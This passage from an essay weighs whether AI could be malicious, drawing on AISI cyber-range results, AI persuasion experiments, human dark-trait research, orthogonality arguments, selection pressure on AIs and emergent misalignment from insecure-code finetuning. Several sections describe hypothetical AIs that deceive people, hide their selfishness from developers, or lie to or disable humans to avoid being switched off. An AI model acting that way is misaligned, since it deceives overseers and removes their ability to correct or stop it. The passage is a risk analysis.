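AISI then built a harder simulation, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reported that two newer OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gave the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4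 hours and cost $168. At that price, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000, less than many companies pay one security expert in a year.

Zero Energy was still easier than a real target in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off an important Windows protection. The network had automatic defences but no security team, no real users and none of the cloud services most organisations use. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems from the start. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British organisations' networks without help. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British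 cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models may be able to do more than the tests showed.

Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a set of challenges using real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite".

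In Zero Energy and The Last Ones, the testers told the models to attack, so the results are evidence about ability, not about what an AI would want. They also concern a kind of harm that criminal gangs already cause: someone who breaks into a company's network may be able to rob the company or shut it down.

### Persuading people

A malicious agent that needs human helpers has to persuade them to help. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Attempts at persuasion typically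 lasted 14 minutes.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than the control conversations, and AI beat them by another 4.6 points. Most of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, professional canvassers asked participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

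The AI's messages averaged 294 words and took less than a second to appear, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is good evidence that an AI with expert ability can outperform experts when it isn't bound by human limits, although the experiment doesn't separate the effects of speed and length. Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from fitting more factual claims into a conversation. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so a malicious persuader would lose little by making things up.

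The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. They also detected no lasting effect on donations.

The participants had also agreed to discuss policy or a respectable charity with a stranger by text for pay, and nobody asked them to commit a crime. Some of Asahara's followers gave him years of their lives and everything they owned. A lead of a few points on an opinion scale is weak evidence that an AI could inspire that kind of devotion.

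### How much harm the comparison supports

On its own, the comparison with humans supports only the claim that an AI could do about as much harm as one capable person. That harm can be very serious, since Shipman killed many of his patients. An AI with his goals, his medical knowledge and the same trust from patients and pharmacists might kill as many people as he did. But somebody would first have to give the AI a comparable position, because an emulation of Shipman on a disconnected computer could not prescribe anything.

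Harm by a group requires agents who cooperate, so the comparison with malicious humans supports the claim that an AI could do such harm only if we assume it could recruit people or run copies that work together. For harm on Stalin's scale, we also have to assume that the AI could gain control of a state or build something equally powerful. The cyber and persuasion results make it more plausible that an AI could do some of this work, but they would be just as informative if no human had ever been malicious. No person or state has ever caused a catastrophe that killed everyone, so the case that an AI could do so has to rest on evidence about machines.

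## Whether greater intelligence would remove malice

Philosophers who expect a truly rational agent to be benevolent can reply to the human existence argument that malice is a kind of mistake. If so, a superintelligence would not make it, and malicious humans show only that minds of limited ability can be malicious.

This reply could rest on either of two claims. The first is that intelligence guarantees goodness, which a single clever, unrepentant human is enough to refute. The American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave the Nazi leaders an intelligence test while they were awaiting trial at Nuremberg. Hermann Göring, who founded the Gestapo, scored 138, which fewer than one person in a hundred reaches. He argued skilfully in court and showed no remorse before he killed himself in 1946.

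The other claim is that enough intelligence guarantees goodness. Göring's example doesn't refute this, because a defender can say that the required level is higher than his or any other human's. But the claim still needs support, and a trend among humans might provide some. If people were steadily less malicious the more intelligent they were, we might expect the trend to continue above the human level.

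### Intelligence and dark traits in humans

Psychologists have mostly studied this question through three personality traits called the "dark triad". Psychopathy combines callousness and manipulation with a lack of guilt, Machiavellianism is a cold readiness to use other people, and narcissism is a sense of superiority and a wish to dominate. None of these is quite the same as malice, but all three involve disregard for other people. Researchers report how closely a trait goes with intelligence as a correlation, r, from −1 to 1. A value near 0 means that someone's intelligence is almost no help in predicting the trait.

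*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples with 10,313 participants, nearly all from the United States and Canada, to test two opposite hypotheses. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that clever people are more likely to have dark traits, perhaps because making enemies harms them less. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people turn to manipulation because they can't get what they want by more respectable means. The average correlations between intelligence and dark traits ranged from −.05 to .03, which supports neither hypothesis.

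But O'Boyle and colleagues left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, groups that may include many of the most dangerous people. Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019) criticised this choice in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* and did a broader analysis. They found that intelligence had a correlation of −.07 with psychopathy and −.13 with antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis that depends more on behaviour than on character. (An earlier version of their analysis, with the same two results, drew on 105 correlations and 27,094 participants.) More intelligent people scored slightly lower on the emotional side of psychopathy, which includes lack of remorse, but slightly higher on its interpersonal side, which includes charm and manipulation.

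The largest of the three analyses, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022), had almost the same result. It found a correlation of −.075 between intelligence and psychopathy across 34,253 people. For Machiavellianism (1,901 people) and narcissism (2,634 people), the correlation was about .02, too small to distinguish from zero. The link with psychopathy came mainly from its impulsive and criminal side, while its interpersonal side was not linked to intelligence. Intelligence may therefore have more to do with whether a callous person behaves recklessly than with whether he is manipulative.

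A correlation of −.075 between intelligence and psychopathy still allows for many intelligent psychopaths. If both traits follow a bell curve and "highly psychopathic" means the most psychopathic 2.5% of the population, about 1.7% of people with an IQ of 130 would be highly psychopathic.

Some results suggest a stronger link. When Michels pooled the raw data from seven studies, with 966 people, the correlation was −.32, possibly because each study covered a narrow range of people, such as inmates of one kind of institution, which can hide a correlation that appears when the groups are combined. Michels still considered the analysis of more than a hundred studies more credible than the seven data sets. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes online tools for better reasoning, found correlations with IQ of −.24 for sadism and −.20 for narcissism in a sample of 701 people. The sadism result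 is the most relevant here, since a sadist wants others to suffer, but it comes from one sample. Even if the correlation between IQ and psychopathy were −.32, about 0.3% of people with an IQ of 130 would be highly psychopathic.

Machiavellianism, the trait one would most expect in a patient schemer, shows no sign of declining with intelligence. Its correlation with IQ was −.02 in the sample from Clearer Thinking. *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* even mentions a later meta-analysis, by Stanek and Ones, that links Machiavellianism with "fluid" intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

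This evidence does not show what happens far outside the human range. If we extend the correlation of −.075 in a straight line, the average psychopathy score is one standard deviation lower at an IQ of 300. That is roughly the difference between an average person and someone in the top sixth. With the correlation of −.32, an IQ just under 150 is enough. But an IQ score compares a person with other people, so it is not clear what an IQ of 300 would mean, and the relationship may not stay linear. Michels looked for a curve in the pooled data and found that one fitted hardly better than a straight line, but the people in that data had an average IQ of 93, so the result cannot rule out a sharp change at much higher intelligence.

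A strong correlation between intelligence and lack of malice would not settle the question either, because insight might have little to do with it. Parents who beat a child may cause him both to do badly on tests and to grow up callous. Clever people also commit fewer crimes on average, but this may be partly because they have more legal ways to get money. The correlation might therefore not hold for machines, which have no childhood and may have no use for a salary.

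There is therefore no clear trend in the human evidence from which to extrapolate that enough intelligence guarantees goodness. Anyone who explains how intelligence leads to goodness also has to say what Göring lacked, given that he knew his victims suffered. One suggestion is that he never properly questioned his own goals.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

The ability to question one's goals is central to Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They examined the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity, which they set out as follows:

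1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI could bring about the end of humanity.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true but that "intelligence" means something different in each. In premise 1 it means general intelligence, the broad kind that humans have. In premise 2, the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goals one already has. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

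They then tried to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If that meaning is general intelligence, premise 2 becomes doubtful. Humans can reflect on their goals and change them, and a person raised to count grains of sand could come to ask whether it was worth doing. It would be strange if an AI that exceeded humans at nearly everything could not do the same.

Müller and Cannon doubted premise 1 if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence. The program AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but it is harmless because it has no information about anything beyond the board. A dangerous version would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Müller and Cannon asked why an AI that can think of bribery could never think that some things matter more than winning at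 Go, and they saw no principled way to allow the first thought but rule out the second.

They argued that anyone who expects the goals of an AI capable of reflection to survive that reflection needs a reason, but they did not prove that such an AI would be good. They also did not conclude that AI is safe, since an AI with only instrumental intelligence could still do a great deal of damage if people designed it or used it badly.

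Malicious humans are some evidence that an intelligent agent can reflect on bad goals and keep them. A fraudster who considers going straight, then decides that he prefers the money, has general intelligence by anyone's standard, and he has reflected on his goals. Müller and Cannon could answer that he reflected badly and that a superintelligence would do it better. But then the ability to reflect is not enough to remove malice, and the question is whether better reflection would lead to better goals.

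### Whether an AI would change its own goals

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that greater intelligence usually would not remove malice. He argued in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that both premises need only instrumental intelligence, because all reasoning serves some goal. He agreed that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, because otherwise humans would be better than it at something.

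He imagined an AI whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Because it has not yet changed its goal, it judges both options by how many paperclips they would lead to, and keeping its current goal nearly always leads to more. More intelligence only makes it better at working this out.

There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor threatens to destroy it and every paperclip in reach if it refuses, and offers to build and maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser agrees and rewrites its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

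Häggström also answered the question about which thoughts an AI could have. A superintelligent Go player could consider the thought that killing everyone is bad, but whether it would accept the thought depends on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", the thought may be false, and intelligence is partly the ability to reject what is false. If "bad" means "causing suffering", the AI can agree that the thought is true and carry on, because it doesn't care about suffering. He compared this single-mindedness to that of a heroin addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for the next shot, presumably knowing that she needs the money.

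The weak point is the assumption that the AI has a single, fixed final goal. Häggström admitted that his reasoning is slightly circular, since the possibility of such goals is part of the theory he was defending. He thought that humans change their goals because they don't clearly know what they want, and an AI might be just as confused. Reflection could then change its goals a good deal, but not necessarily for the better. A confused young man who thinks hard about the meaning of his life may become a doctor, but he may also join a violent cult.

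Häggström then listed three things that would have to be true for a superintelligence to become moral whatever goal it started with. There must be objective moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover them, and knowing them must compel the agent to act on them. He called this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute each part, and Häggström was sceptical too, but he did not claim to have refuted it.

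Even if all three conditions hold, an AI without malice might still endanger people. Bostrom once considered what would follow if pleasure were the only thing of value. A superintelligence would then have a moral reason to rearrange matter into whatever form produces the most pleasure, and human brains are probably not that form. As a compromise, he suggested that it convert almost the whole accessible universe but leave us the Milky Way. An AI that killed everyone for this reason would not be indifferent to welfare, and it would not be doing wrong by its own standard.

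Häggström also described an intermediate possibility, which he credited to Armstrong. As an AI reflects and improves itself, its goals might settle at one of several stable end points, depending on where they started, as rain on a mountain range drains into one of several valleys. Its makers would have less choice over its final goals than the orthogonality thesis suggests, but they would still have to give it initial goals that led to the right end point.

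### Moral learning and moral motivation

The philosopher Peter Railton (2020) suggested that learning what matters morally may be closely connected to learning about the world in general. A child who learns to notice that her brother is upset is learning both a fact about him and something about how to treat him. If the two kinds of learning share a common basis, engineers could not easily build a highly capable AI without moral sensitivity, and attempts to remove it would damage the AI's other abilities. Railton claimed only that capable systems would tend to be moral by default, not that an immoral superintelligence is impossible.

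He drew part of his evidence from the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, and there is some support for a connection. The meta-analysis *Cold hearts and dark minds* examined how dark traits relate to cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. The correlation for psychopathy was −.23, so more psychopathic people tend to be somewhat worse at it. But the correlation was only −.09 for Machiavellianism and .06 for narcissism (not clearly different from zero), so people who use others are apparently not much worse at understanding them.

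The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replied both to Railton and to Müller and Cannon. He pointed out that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, while moral reasoning is an ability. A superintelligence might answer moral questions better than anyone ever has without wanting to act on its answers. If it only wants to make paperclips, its skill at ethics gives it no motive to stop.

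This works well against the idea that a clever AI would notice its mistake. It is less convincing against Railton, who was talking about responsiveness to moral considerations, which may involve caring about them as well as recognising them. Perhaps a child learns to read faces partly because she minds when people are sad, and a child who didn't mind would never learn to do it well. Dung accepted that evidence of this kind would matter, writing that critics of the orthogonality thesis need to show that an agent can't have or learn certain abilities without certain goals. He thought the arguments he discussed did not even attempt this, but Railton's seems to be at least a step towards it. The best evidence against Railton may be the people of ordinary or high intelligence who seem to have learned almost everything except concern for others.

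Dung also considered whether moral knowledge could supply the missing motive. According to moral internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that an action is right has some motivation to do it. If there are objective moral truths and a superintelligence would know them, it seems to follow that it would want to act on them. Both views are common among specialists in the foundations of ethics. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of these specialists accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths and 41% towards internalism, compared with 45% for the opposite of internalism.

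Dung replied that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement and doesn't predict how a clever agent will behave. He gave the example of an "amoralist", a person who fully understands moral theory but feels no pull to follow it. Such a person might be a professor of ethics, and psychopaths may be real examples. Internalists don't usually deny that people like this exist. They say that when the amoralist calls killing wrong, he isn't making a genuine moral judgement. An internalist could say the same of a superintelligence that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, but it would still have killed them.

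For evidence about machines, Dung turned to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a score. Engineers choose what earns the score, and they can train a very capable system to pursue something pointless. Game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever, collecting points, because only points counted. Dung left open whether every scoring rule could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. If only some can, having those abilities would limit which goals a system could have.

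### Designers who try to prevent it

Armstrong argued against the claim that all superintelligences would end up with the same morality, or one of a few. He thought much of its appeal came from its wording. It sounds plausible that all rational beings would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all very efficient algorithms would carry out the same task. He quoted a commenter who had asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

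Armstrong's main argument concerns designers with immoral aims, who would try to keep their AI from becoming moral. A dictator, for example, might want an AI that will keep his family in power forever. If he has heard that very intelligent AIs become humanitarians, he can have his engineers test each version for signs of sympathy and start again when they find any. Capable AIs with the same goal may help the engineers. If all superintelligences converge on one morality, every such effort must fail, even though the builders know what to expect and are trying to prevent it. The same must be true for nearly every other goal a builder might have. Armstrong concluded that convergence is very unlikely.

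One could object that the dictator may be unable to control his AI's goals at all. Armstrong answered that if the builders miss their target, it is unclear why the result should always be the same benevolent AI. Bugs and accidents normally lead to many different results, so we would expect failed attempts to produce a wider range of goals.

He acknowledged that his argument is weaker against the more modest claim that a superintelligence could not have certain goals. Perhaps, for some undiscovered reason, no superintelligence could enjoy cruelty for its own sake, even though it could have thousands of other goals. That would rule out a sadistic AI, but not one that is indifferent to people and wants only to make paperclips.

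Armstrong also argued that the dictator could use an "Oracle", a superintelligence that does nothing but answer questions accurately. The dictator could connect it to an AI of human ability that shares his aims. This AI would think of possible actions, ask the Oracle what each would lead to, and choose the one that best kept the family in power. Together the two systems would behave like a superintelligence with the dictator's goal. To rule this out, a critic has to say that nobody could build an Oracle, or that it would refuse to help or give misleading answers.

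A commenter on Armstrong's draft objected that an AI might need "philosophical ability", a talent for solving confusing problems that nobody knows how to formalise, to improve itself beyond a certain point. The same talent might lead every AI that has it to one particular goal. The commenter reasoned that good philosophers dislike arbitrariness, so a perfect philosopher might decide that every goal is arbitrary except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain. This would explain how the dictator's engineers could fail every time, because the same ability that made their AI powerful enough to be useful would also make it abandon the dictator.

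Someone else in the discussion asked how avoiding arbitrary goals would help an agent achieve the goal it already has, which is close to Häggström's point about paperclips. Armstrong replied that we don't know enough about philosophy to rule the possibility out or to call it likely. The commenter still thought "very unlikely" was too strong, and a precise estimate seems hard to defend on either side.

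Even if the commenter was right, intelligence would remove malice only once it reached a certain level. An AI could be cleverer than Göring, and cleverer than the people trying to catch it, and still be below that level. A malicious designer who understood this could also deliberately keep the AI's intelligence just below it.

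## Whether the causes of human malice apply to AI

Even if greater intelligence doesn't remove malice, it may not create it either. Göring's cruelty had causes other than his intelligence, and a critic of the human existence argument can say that a machine would have none of them. On this view, people dominate others, take revenge and enjoy cruelty because of their evolution and upbringing. A designed machine has no ancestors who fought over mates and food, and no childhood in which it could have been abused.

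The best-known version of this objection comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he wrote that despots and psychopathic killers are products of natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. He thought that people who fear a robot takeover imagine intelligent machines with the psychology of an alpha male. In *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), he argued that human brains combine the ability to reason with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is competitive. He wrote that a designed AI could just as easily resemble the shmoos of the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for hungry humans.

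Pinker identifies a relevant difference between humans and machines, so his objection is a good reply to the argument by analogy, but it doesn't affect the deductive argument. He accepts that a machine could in principle duplicate the powers of the human mind, and he holds that goals are separate from intelligence, a view close to the orthogonality thesis. If an AI could "just as easily" be a shmoo, it could also be a conqueror, though Pinker claims we have no reason to expect one.

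The objection also applies to kindness. The same evolutionary history that made people capable of revenge made them want to comfort a crying baby, and a machine without that history has neither tendency. Yudkowsky made a similar point in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008), a LessWrong essay, in reply to people who suggested raising an AI with love. A child responds to loving parents because human genes build a brain that responds to them. He thought it would be easier to program an AI to be nice outright than to program it to become nice if its parents are kind. By the same reasoning, cruel treatment would not make a machine callous unless something in it reacted to cruelty as a child does.

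Alexander Kruel, a frequent critic of LessWrong's views on AI, made a related objection based on engineering. In the 2014 thread, he accepted that artificial evolution, or an imitation of the brain's circuits, might produce an AI that was both unfriendly and capable. But he thought an AI designed by people would very probably either work as intended or be unable to take over the world. His reasoning seems to be that a serious mistake in a program usually stops it from working, and that a designer careless enough to get the goal wrong would presumably get the planning wrong too.

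Someone replied that this fairly describes what developers want, but not the designs they are likely to find first. The mathematically simplest general agents maximise whatever score they are given, and nothing in their equations refers to peace, happiness or love. Google Maps will never turn the solar system into computers to find a shorter route, but an agent like AIXI would. Kruel had corresponded with researchers who study such models, and he doubted that anyone could turn them into a practical AI.

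Both of them were discussing AI that people design, which is not quite how engineers make the most capable systems today. Engineers write a training procedure, which then sets billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. A mistake in such a system's goals doesn't necessarily damage its abilities.

### Whether AIs would evolve

Pinker also assumed that AI systems do not evolve. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, quotes the AI pioneer Yann LeCun making the same assumption: AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to develop a survival instinct. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks that AI systems will go through it. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection requires three conditions:

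1. The members of a population vary.
2. Some variants survive and reproduce better than others.
3. Offspring resemble their parents.

None of these conditions requires DNA. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems meet all three, because many systems exist, some succeed while others fail, and developers copy the successful ones.

In a story he called speculative, he described how this could produce selfish machines. A responsible company tells its AI not to break the law, while a less responsible rival tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it does better whenever an undetected crime would be profitable. Other companies have to copy it or lose business, so deceptive machines spread even though nobody intends to create them. Meanwhile, a firm whose AI has run its advertising for a year without mistakes stops checking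 the work, and later lets the AI use bank accounts and hire and fire people.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, uses "selfish" for any trait that expands the influence of AIs at the expense of humans, whether or not malice is involved. An AI that leaves people jobless by automating their work is selfish in this sense even if it has no concept of humans. Because this broad definition could cover a cheap and popular accounting program, the conclusion is easier to defend but less alarming.

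In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems roughly meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. Breeders kill dogs that attack people, or keep those dogs from reproducing, so many breeds are meek and obedient. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Selection tends to produce selfishness when nobody guides it, and Hendrycks's evidence about selfish organisms comes mostly from this kind of blind selection.

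Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by this test AI systems are still domesticated. People at OpenAI decided what to build and release, so GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 through competition with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich accepted that something domesticated can still be dangerous, since some breeders want vicious dogs and an army may want lethal machines.

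Boudry thinks competition between companies couldn't breed selfish AIs that nobody wants, since customers want safe products. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. But passengers find out about crashes, whereas the customers of a deceptive AI may never learn that it deceived them. The victim may also be someone other than the customer. A company whose AI secretly cheats suppliers might be delighted with the results. The comparison with airlines therefore doesn't answer Hendrycks's example of the AI that avoids getting caught.

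A clever AI might also work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich agreed that a selfish AI would do this, but said the deception can't explain how selfishness evolved, because the AI would already have to be selfish. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, though it leaves open whether an AI could become selfish in some other way.

The two sides agree that if AIs "went feral" by copying themselves without human control, selection could be blind, and the AIs best at surviving and taking resources would spread. They disagree about how close this is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI* (2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without that control, and suggests that AI capable of evolving may soon emerge from current trends. Viktor Müller, a biologist,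 warned in an announcement by HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, that evolving AI would be "particularly hard to control". Boudry replied in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that we are further from feral AI than the three researchers suggest. But he agrees that evolution deserves more attention, and he noted that humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. Viruses can resist eradication without any intelligence, so feral programs might be a serious problem long before any could think like a person.

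If Hendrycks is right, humans are relevant as an example of what selection does to intelligent agents. But malicious humans aren't especially good evidence of its effects, because a cuckoo chick that pushes the other eggs out of the nest illustrates selfishness produced by selection just as well as a murderer does.

### Indifference as the danger

Many people who fear AI agree with Pinker that a machine would lack human motives. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky warned against reading such motives into machines. His example was an old science fiction magazine cover showing a monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and assumed the monster would too, though a creature with a different evolutionary history would have no reason to. He thought people make the same mistake when they expect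 an AI to be resentful or grateful. People are used to predicting what others will do by imagining themselves in the same position. This works because human minds are built almost alike, and it may fail completely with an AI. Yudkowsky feared an AI that would neither love nor hate people but could use their atoms for something else.

*Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) gives the more familiar example of suburb builders, who don't hate ants but destroy their colonies because they want houses there and are much more powerful. Torres was replying to the science writer Michael Shermer, who had quoted Pinker to support his own view that a computer would not be evil. According to Torres, no serious expert worries about an evil superintelligence. This describes the usual concern about AI whose makers mean well, but it goes too far as a general claim,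 since Yampolskiy considered AI built to do harm the more important problem.

Deception may not require malice either. In the Cold Takes post *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky compared an AI assistant with the chess program Deep Blue, which chose moves that led towards checkmate without desiring checkmate as a person desires food. If someone asks an assistant to buy a great television for a great price, lying to the seller or breaking into a shop's computer might be good "moves" towards that result. An assistant that searches for good moves could find these without any ill will.

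Karnofsky also explained how training could teach an AI to deceive. If a person rewards answers that seem correct, then whenever that person is mistaken, they will reward an answer that agrees with the mistake over an honest one. So an AI that says whatever the person will believe scores higher overall than one that tells the truth. He assumed for simplicity that developers take no specific measures against this, so his argument describes a tendency that they would have to counteract.

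Pinker considers the fear of misguided goals self-refuting. In Popular Science, he wrote that the scenario depends on people being clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and on the AI being brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what its makers meant. His point about testing is reasonable, although Karnofsky worries that tests will remove only the bad behaviour that testers can detect. His point about stupidity is hard to reconcile with his own view that thinking and wanting are separate, since an AI could understand its makers' wishes without sharing them.

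If indifference is the danger, malicious humans are a poor model of it, since a torturer pays close attention to his victim's feelings. The human comparison is also less necessary, because indifference, unlike cruelty, needs no special cause. Chess programs and rivers are already indifferent to human welfare. A machine's lack of evolved drives, which reassured Pinker, then becomes a reason for concern, because the machine also lacks evolved sympathy.

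Indifference is dangerous only when the indifferent agent is powerful and has goals that conflict with what people need. A thermostat is indifferent but harms nobody. Ordinary humans illustrate this danger better than murderers do, because builders destroy anthills every day without being bad people.

The line between indifference and malice is also less clear in an agent that understands people. Builders don't have to deceive ants, but humans can switch a machine off, and a machine that foresees this may lie to them or disable them to finish its task. It would then be malicious in the same way as the robber who beats the shopkeeper, even if it felt no hatred.

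### Byrnes's argument for ruthlessness

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who wrote *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* in 2026, also thinks that a machine would lack evolved human drives, but he draws the opposite conclusion from Pinker's. By a "ruthless sociopath" he means an agent that lies, cheats and steals whenever this benefits it and does not care whether anyone lives or dies. His argument goes roughly like this:

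1. A superintelligence could do things, such as inventing new sciences, that random actions would almost never achieve.
2. In practice, only two methods find such actions: searching for whatever achieves an objective, and imitating skilled humans.
3. Systems that search for whatever achieves an objective are ruthless unless their makers find a way to prevent it.
4. Imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what humans already know.
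5. So a superintelligence would have to rely on search, and would be ruthless by default.

Premise 3 concerns reinforcement learning and planning programs, which are built to find actions that produce a high score by any available means. If the objective is for a person to be happy, the best plan may be to drug him by force. A penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Byrnes says that people who built such systems before language models became popular know this from experience. He doesn't object to ruthlessness in a program that plays chess or designs computer chips, where it does no harm.

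Several commenters objected that humans also search for ways to achieve their goals, yet most are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts from evolution, which make people care about their friends, feel pride and want to fit in. He takes this as a sign that a similar solution probably exists for machines, but nobody knows what it is. He can't rule out that producing a kind human mind requires a human body, a human community and a childhood at human speed.

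One commenter suggested that people evolved to be trustworthy because their companions were good at spotting false friends, and that developers could select AIs in the same way. Developers might even do it better, since they can examine an AI's inner workings and test it in many situations. Byrnes replied that evolution shaped what the human brain finds rewarding, whereas programmers normally write an AI's rewards themselves, and training on those rewards would favour a convincing pretence at least as much as real honesty. The commenter answered that a pretence is hard to keep up. Byrnes disagreed, because people easily switch between discussing a television show's plot and discussing its actors. He thinks most people find lying exhausting for emotional reasons that a sociopath would not have.

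Another objection was that a planning system maximises its own evaluation of the future, which might depend on learned concepts such as loyalty or keeping promises. But the commenter who raised it acknowledged that a long enough search may find plans that the system rates as loyal although they are not.

Byrnes has less support for premise 2. When commenters asked how he knew that only two methods exist, he answered that many people would be working on any other plausible route to superintelligence, and he would have heard of it. This is a reason to doubt that a third method is close, but one could still exist.

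Because of premise 4, Byrnes does not find today's language models reassuring. They learn mainly by imitating what people have written, and he thinks they are mild because most of those people are not ruthless. He proposed a thought experiment to show the limits of imitation. Human beings had no teachers from outside, yet since the Stone Age they have invented writing, science and industry. If millions of language models were sealed in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years, Byrnes doubts that current models would make comparable progress. That would require them to keep updating themselves with new ideas, and they would need a way to choose which ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right to them, their errors would accumulate, whereas if they chose according to an objective, its influence would over the centuries replace whatever kindness they had learned from humans.

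The commenters' best replies were about this step. One argued that developers could keep training a model's character while it learns, and that people often interpret new experiences in ways that reinforce their existing values. This commenter thought it more than 50% likely that such methods would produce AIs that are simply nice. Another pointed out that a really good imitation of humans would include both their ability to invent things and their restraining social instincts. Byrnes answered that a model that had watched a thousand students learn a branch of mathematics would learn the mathematics and the students' typical mistakes, but not the general process of learning something new. He admits that he is not completely confident in this prediction about the limits of language models.

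He also said he would be "DEFINITELY" confused, and his view would be weakened, if a company trained an AI entirely by reinforcement learning, without first training it to imitate human text, and the AI turned out not to be psychopathic.

Human psychopaths matter less to this argument than to the argument by analogy. They may show what can happen when a planning mind has weak social instincts, but the prediction would be the same if every human had strong ones. Evidence from human minds matters mainly as an objection to the argument, because kind humans show that an agent can pursue difficult goals without being ruthless.

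### Malicious characters in language models

Language models do not need evolved drives to behave like malicious people, because they learn from what people have written. Their training text includes the words of fraudsters, bullies, war criminals and fictional villains. A model that predicts this text well must be able to continue a villain's speech or a nurse's. Developers then train it to play one character, a helpful assistant.

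Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found by accident how easily that character can change. In *Emergent Misalignment*, they further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about violence, power or hatred. They then asked the model about unrelated matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the retrained model gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The retrained model said that AI should enslave humans, gave a bored user dangerous advice about medicines, and chose leading Nazis as guests for a dinner party. The rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions, and the effect was weaker in the open models they tested.

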